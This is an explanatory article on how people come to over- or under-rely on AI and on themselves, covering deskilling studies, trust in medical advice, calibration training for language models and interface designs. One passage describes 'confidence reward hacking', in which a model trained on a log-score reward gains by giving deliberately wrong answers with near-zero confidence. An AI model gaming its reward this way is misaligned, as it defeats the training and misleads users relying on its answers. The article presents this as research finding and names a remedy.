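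On a scale from 1 to 5, students with neither ChatGPT nor the training had an average mark of about 2.1, and ChatGPT raised the average by about 0.86. The training didn't raise marks, but trained students explained causes and stated tests of their claims more often, and their ideas were more varied. These effects persisted when students also had ChatGPT. The raters used a standard marking scheme that gave little credit for unusual ideas.

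Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people continue to use a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available. That is encouraging, but the students had learned the skill only minutes earlier, and the researchers had asked them to use it. Some students may have passed that request on to ChatGPT, and the experiment did not track who did the reasoning. The trial also did not test anyone without AI afterwards, so it can't show how a year of using ChatGPT would affect the skill. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

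### Six months of problem-solving

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German college three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. They asked how confident participants were in checking AI output. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last.

Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct. Hümmer and colleagues see a "verification bottleneck", in which AI makes answers easy to produce and leaves people with the harder job of checking them.

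The fall from 95% to 48% is between easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill over the six months. Only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether its answer was correct, so the 35-point gap may compare different groups of people. Participants also joined and left between surveys, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues call it an exploratory pilot and say it cannot establish cause. The results are still a reason to test, in a larger group, whether people continue to believe AI answers after they realise that they can't check them.

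### Go after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have had about ten years to adjust to machines that play better than they do. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Strong programs soon became available to everyone.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to judge moves that professionals made over several decades. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Human moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good.

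Players normally can't consult a program during a professional match, so this was an improvement in unaided skill. As in the Polish study, the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, because professionals everywhere gained access to strong programs at about the same time. Some of the improvement may also come from memorising openings that programs often play, which a program would rate highly. Even so, there is no sign that a decade of being outplayed by programs has made professionals worse at Go.

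Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". This was a loss of motivation, and he did not say he had become a worse player or stopped trusting his judgement. Shin and colleagues measured players' moves but not their confidence, so their results can't show whether other players now trust themselves more or less. A player who studies with a program may play better than ever while feeling less sure of each move, because the program reveals mistakes that no human opponent would have noticed.

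Medicine and law may not follow the same course as Go. A Go player knows within hours who won, and a program can then show which moves lost ground. A doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, or may hear about it years later, when the patient has cancer. A flaw in a patent may stay hidden until someone challenges the patent in court.

Go players also have a strong reason to practise without AI, because they have to compete without it. Clinics and law firms, by contrast, buy AI for use in the work itself. If the Go results apply elsewhere, they probably apply to work in which people train with AI, get quick and reliable feedback, and then regularly perform without AI.

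### Trust in human experts

Patients who see AI match their doctors might begin to trust doctors less. Experiments suggest that people's reactions to medical advice depend on whether they know its source.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that people rated the same medical answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they were labelled as coming from an AI, or from a doctor working with AI, than when they were labelled as coming from a doctor alone. A doctor who admits to using AI may therefore lose some of a patient's trust even if the advice is just as good.

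*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared answers written by doctors with answers written by an AI. Participants had trouble telling them apart. They trusted the AI's accurate answers more than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors'. So people may prefer what an AI writes while still saying they would prefer a doctor.

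Neither experiment followed the same people over time, so neither can show whether people shift their trust from doctors to AI. People may also come to trust AI more without trusting doctors any less. Opinion surveys that cover only AI can't show such a shift either. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, most American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The survey took place only weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed a great deal since.

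Experts who still trust their own judgement may defer to an AI because other people trust it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, asks what happens when a doctor overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong. The doctor would have to defend that decision, perhaps to a patient or a court with more trust in AI than in doctors, and so might find it safer to agree with the AI.

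People may also respond to AI by changing which abilities they value. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality or a sense of morality, as more essential to being human. This may help explain how people can be outperformed at a task without thinking less of humanity. But the participants read only a short text and answered questions about humans in general, and they were not professionals whose own work AI had begun to match. A lawyer who decides that empathy matters more than drafting may feel better about the AI's drafts, but that decision won't help the lawyer find mistakes in them.

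### The comparison with calculators

Most people who use a calculator have become slower at long division, and few regret it. Losing some skills to AI may be just as harmless. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in a letter about the Polish study, describing what happened as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less at what the tool does well and give more attention to other parts of the job. For example, a doctor might spend less effort on scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must first establish whether the fall was real.

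If skill falls, the harm depends on how good the AI is and whether it is always available. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 adenomas, an AI finds 90, and their misses are unrelated. Together they find 98, because the doctor catches 8 of the 10 that the AI misses. The table shows what happens if the doctor's rate falls to 60, and if the AI becomes less accurate, perhaps because the clinic buys a new camera.

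| Doctor's own skill | Without AI | With an AI that finds 90 | With an AI that finds 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80 | 80 | 98 | 94 |
| Finds 60 | 60 | 96 | 88 |

With the good AI, a doctor who has lost skill misses 2 more adenomas in every 100 than one who hasn't, but patients are still much better off than with a skilled doctor and no AI. This is the strongest case for the calculator argument. The doctor who has lost skill misses 6 more if the AI gets worse and 20 more if it stops working. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this point, and say that reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need if the AI fails or misleads them.

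People who are out of practice at long division can usually still rely on a calculator, because it almost never makes mistakes of its own and they can catch most typing errors by estimating the answer. In colonoscopy, however, AI may weaken the same skill a doctor needs to notice what it has missed. A lawyer who checks an AI's draft faces a similar risk, because knowing what a good draft contains is a large part of being able to write one.

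Schools usually teach arithmetic before they let children depend on calculators. A junior lawyer who has always drafted with AI may never have learned the drafting skills that a senior lawyer could safely forget. Comparing AI to calculators is therefore more reassuring for experts who delegate a routine part of their work to a reliable tool than for beginners who are expected to supervise it one day.

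## What helps people trust AI and themselves to the right degree

Beginners and out-of-practice experts who have to supervise an AI need some way to tell which of its answers to doubt. Developers can train the model to signal when it is likely to be wrong, designers can change how answers appear on the screen, and users can change how they work.

Any of these changes can reduce overreliance simply by making people doubt all of the AI's answers. Suppose a person accepts 90% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 70% and 40%. Overreliance falls by 20 points, but underreliance rises by the same amount, and discrimination stays at 0.65. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 answers the person now rejects 4 more wrong ones and 16 more right ones.

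### Training a model to state its confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to put an accurate number on their confidence. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The model first answered a trivia question. In a separate step, it rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10, and only this rating affected the score.

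If c is the stated confidence as a fraction, the reward is ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Both are negative, so the reward works as a penalty. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, it is 0.51 if the answer is right and 0.92 if it is wrong.

If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

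p × ln(c) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals p. With a 70% chance of being right, the model expects to lose 0.61 if it states 70%, 0.76 if it states 90% and 0.69 if it states 50%. Exaggerated confidence and exaggerated doubt both cost it something. The developers don't need to know p for any particular question, because over thousands of questions the model earns more when its confidence matches its accuracy.

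In the main experiment, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 and tested it on new trivia questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 35 points | 2 points |
| Discrimination | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Questions answered correctly | 63% | 63% |

Before the training, the model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards it used more of the scale, and its lower numbers tended to go with its wrong answers.

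The gains were smaller on other kinds of question. On medical exam questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 45 points to 11, and discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, the gap stayed at nearly 30 points and discrimination rose only from 0.54 to 0.64. The experiment tested only small models and did not include any users.

Getting useful confidence scores doesn't require training. When the researchers had the original model answer each trivia question several times and used the agreement between its answers as a confidence score, discrimination was 0.82. This takes more computation per question than using a trained model, which only has to write one extra number.

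Bani-Harouni and colleagues had a good reason to leave the answers out of the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the same reward trains both the answers and the stated confidence. The best possible reward is zero, and a model can get very close to it by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. A genuine attempt with a 70% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.61, so the wrong answer gets a higher reward. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and found that it can happen for some of the questions in realistic training data.

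A different reward avoids the problem by adding a point for being right. If the model states confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². A model whose stated confidence matches its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is 0.49 when p is 70%. A deliberately wrong answer earns zero at best. The reward comes from Damani and colleagues' method for training a model for accuracy and calibration together, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes.

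### Training a model to abstain

When a model gives a confidence score, the user still has to decide whether it is high enough to rely on the answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to decide whether to answer based on a confidence target in the user's prompt. If the target is 80%, the model should answer when it has more than an 80% chance of being right, and otherwise abstain.

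The work by He and colleagues started from the scoring rule against guessing, in which the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the target. Wu and colleagues had already tried to train a model this way, but the model behaved much the same whatever the target was. According to He and colleagues, the failure comes from a standard training step. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group (the standard deviation).

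Suppose half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their spread is 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives final scores of +1 and −1. With a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their spread is 5, so the final scores are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the spread removes the difference between the two targets that was meant to teach the model to be more careful.

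He and colleagues left out the division, which makes the scores +5 and −5 in the second case. Questions with high targets could then dominate the training and make it unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions. Multiplying all the rewards for a target by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

The smaller of their two models did respond to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. A user who asked for 90% accuracy would therefore have received answers to only about half of the questions, and those answers would still have been about 9 percentage points less accurate than requested. When the model had to answer every question, it was about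 as accurate as one with ordinary training.

The method worked well on difficult mathematics problems, where raising a low target removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. It worked badly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, where the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by 37 points on average. This implies that it was right on about 9% of the questions it answered, compared with 8% when it had to answer them all. Its overall score was better than that of a model with ordinary training, which suggests that it abstained more often, but it could barely separate the questions it would get right from the rest. He and colleagues suggest that confidence training can do less when a model lacks the facts. Readers also have little chance of spotting errors in facts they don't know.

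Companies can also state in writing how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Only tests can show whether a model behaves that way. Researchers can test whether a model is honest about uncertainty by asking it questions it can't answer, and whether it treats users consistently by changing only who seems to be asking. To learn whether a model helps people keep judging independently, researchers have to test those people without the model. Measured behaviour varies a great deal between companies' models, as the AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon showed.

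### Whether people act on calibrated scores

Even an accurate confidence score may not change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* using programs that predicted rain and loan repayments, not language models. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Some participants saw the program's original scores and others saw calibrated ones.

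Calibration reduced the average gap between the scores and the actual results from about 9 points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. But it made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores, or to how much they said they trusted the program. The original scores were already fairly accurate, which may be part of the reason, since few people would plan a picnic differently if the chance of rain was 60% rather than 69%.

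People's decisions followed the calibrated scores more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated them. The idea of exaggerating them comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, a designer who wants them to act on an 80% chance can display 90%.

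However, an exaggerated score is no longer calibrated, and anyone who takes it literally will be overconfident. The experiment by Nizri and colleagues shows that developers can't assume people will use an accurate score well. It doesn't show that exaggeration improved discrimination, because they measured how closely decisions followed the scores, not whether people made better decisions.

### Marking or hiding doubtful passages

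Readers can't tell from a single score for a long answer which sentence is wrong. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared ways to deal with individual claims. They had 148 IBM employees each read four short biographies written by ChatGPT and, after each one, judge whether a statement about the person was correct. Human fact-checkers had marked about 43% of the claims in the biographies as wrong. Participants could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page to check.

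| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

The researchers made false claims vague by replacing a wrong detail with something less precise, such as "another country" in place of "Paris". Participants judged statements more accurately when false claims were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Those who read the removed or vague versions also trusted the AI more than those who read the unmarked version, which was justified because the text was more accurate. The differences in correct judgements between these two versions and the unmarked one could be due to chance.

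Surprisingly, highlighting the false claims did not help, even though it gave readers more information than unmarked text did. Some may have relied on the highlights instead of checking. Fewer readers with highlights opened Wikipedia, although that difference could be due to chance.

In the experiment, Do and Geyer used the fact-checkers' labels to decide what to hide, so the results show what hiding can do when the detector is perfect. A real program would hide some true claims and miss some false ones. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a program flags 15 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones. Removing the flagged claims raises the share of true claims from 80% to 94%. But the reader loses 8 true claims, and the 5 remaining false ones are in a text that appears to have passed a check.

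Hiding errors also makes it harder for people to learn where a model is weak. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by moving the mouse over it. That would help people who want to check the text, but anyone who reveals it without checking would see the false claims again.

### Words of doubt and sources to check

A model's answers can also include expressions of doubt, leaving the reader to investigate. Do and Geyer cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and helped people judge answers more accurately. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence also narrowed the discrimination gap.

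*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sohn, Hong and Park, tested whether such phrases also make people open the sources. Six people saw a chatbot's quiz answers and decided whether to accept them. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half had a source clearly unrelated to the question. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of the others. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched the question and 16% of those whose source did not.

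That is a large change in checking for such a small change in wording, but six people are too few to establish it. The results are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, though they shouldn't have been able to tell the two apart.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. By design, half the answers were right whether or not the source matched, so neither checking the source nor heeding the chatbot's doubt could help people find the wrong ones. If a real chatbot added "I'm not sure" to every answer, people would probably learn to ignore it, just as the general warning icon failed to reduce trust in the experiment on verification tools.

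### Comparing several answers

A model's guesses often change when it is asked again, so an interface can expose them by showing several answers together. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried this with 15 blind or partially sighted people. These users often rely on AI to describe pictures but can't check the descriptions by looking.

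Three models each described nine images three times. For some images, participants received one description. For others, they received either a list of all nine descriptions of the image or a combined version with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. The table leaves out irrelevant remarks and comments about matters of opinion.

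| What participants received | Unreliable claims found | False alarms | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 5.8 |
| List of nine | 69 | 17 | 4.8 |
| Combined version and summary | 91 | 13 | 3.9 |

False alarms fell from 22% of participants' objections with one description to 13% with the summary. The share would have risen if participants had just become suspicious of everything, so the drop suggests that they became better at telling when an objection was warranted, as well as less trusting.

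The figures exaggerate the improvement, though, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Chen and colleagues did not count all the reliable and unreliable claims participants could have pointed out, so we can't calculate discrimination exactly. They also chose difficult images, for which lower trust was appropriate. A fair test would include easy images and check whether people still trusted good descriptions.

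Nearly all the objections to the list and the summary were about inconsistencies, so this method can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. It can also make people doubt a true detail that only one model mentions. One participant objected to a correct statement about Romania on a map because some of the descriptions left it out. Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes, unless the models have the same gaps.

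### Answering before seeing the AI

Some interfaces make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, an approach known as cognitive forcing. An interface can ask for the person's own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request.

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can notice when they disagree with it. Suppose the imaginary assistant is right on 88 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the user is right on 75. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 31 questions, which include 9 of the assistant's 12 mistakes. A user who looks up just those 31 answers in a reliable source ends up with 97 right. Looking up 31 answers at random would find only about 4 of the mistakes.

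Using disagreement with the AI to decide which answers to check works only for people who know something about the subject. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will disagree with the AI on half of the questions and find half of its mistakes, which is no better than checking at random. Seeing the AI's answer first can also hide a disagreement, because people may adopt that answer without realising they would have answered differently.

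Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't keep people's self-confidence independent of the AI's. Participants in the income experiment by Li and colleagues always answered first, but their confidence still moved towards the AI's. Showing advice only on request may not help much either. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants who had to ask for the AI's advice abstained almost as rarely as those who saw it automatically.

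An interface can show reasons to reject the AI's answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, seeing arguments for and against the answer seemed to help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, though the groups were small. Paying people for accuracy while giving them feedback also led them to override more of an AI's mistakes, but few workplaces could do both after every answer.

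### Calibrating self-confidence

People who overestimate their own accuracy are likely to reject good advice from an AI. They can test themselves by writing down how sure they are of their own answer before seeing the AI's, and later recording whether they were right. If they were 90% sure of 50 answers and got 35 right, they should lower their confidence in such answers to about 70%. With only 50 answers, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, but that whole range is below 90%.

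Li and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this kind of feedback, since participants who received it were less influenced by the AI's confidence when judging their own. But participants received the feedback immediately, while people at work may wait months to learn whether they were right.

Correcting people's overall self-confidence doesn't show them which of their answers to keep, and correcting their overall trust in an AI has the same limit. Separate records of people's accuracy on different kinds of task can help, because someone may be overconfident about contracts and underconfident about arithmetic. These records have to cover answers given without AI, since a good score achieved with AI doesn't show how well a person works alone.

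### Whether people will keep checking

Most of these measures take effort that people may soon stop making. Readers in the citation experiment checked only about 10% of the answers that had sources, and none of Do and Geyer's designs clearly increased the use of Wikipedia. Participants also tended to prefer having less to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated working with the AI at 3.8 when it removed false claims, 3.4 when it highlighted them and 3.2 when it left them unmarked, though these differences could be due to chance.

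Chen and colleagues' study seems to contradict this, because 14 of the 15 participants preferred seeing several versions to seeing one, even though it meant more reading. But they objected to extra work when it was badly organised. Thirteen said the list of nine descriptions was too much to take in, especially with software that reads text aloud, and 11 chose the summary of differences as their favourite.

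But these people had more reason than most to want a check, and they were paid for a single session. When they could try the system on their own images, 14 of the 18 they chose involved high stakes, such as a medical question or the path of a tornado. They may not want a summary of disagreements for everyday images, such as holiday photographs. Neither this experiment nor the others on interfaces followed people for long enough to show whether they would keep checking after several months.

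People are more likely to keep checking if they do it only when it is worth the time, which is when

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

If 5% of answers are wrong, and a two-minute check catches 80% of the errors, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. If only 1% of answers are wrong, that threshold rises to 250 minutes.

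Whether and how to check an AI's answer depends on the task. A person choosing a name for a cat doesn't need to check anything. A programmer can run a test that catches many errors at once, so they may have little need to inspect every line of a small script. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine should look it up even if the AI is nearly always right.

### A procedure for users

1. Before asking, consider what a wrong answer would cost. If it would cost little and the AI is usually right on such questions, accept the answer and move on.
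2. If the answer matters, write down your own answer first and how sure you are of it. Write "I don't know" if that is the truth.
3. Ask the question neutrally, without suggesting an answer, and tell the AI that it may say it doesn't know.
4. If the answer depends on a rare or precise fact, ask again in a new conversation or use a different model. Treat a different answer as a warning, but don't treat the same answer as proof.
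5. If you disagree with the AI or still have doubts, look up the fact in a reliable source. Open any source the AI cites and see whether it supports the claim. Asking the AI "Are you sure?" is not a check.
6. If you can't check, use whichever answer is more likely to be right on this kind of question, yours or the AI's. If a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, leave the question open.
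7. When you learn the truth, record whether you and the AI were right, with a separate record for each kind of task. Do some of the work without AI, so that you know how good your own judgement is.
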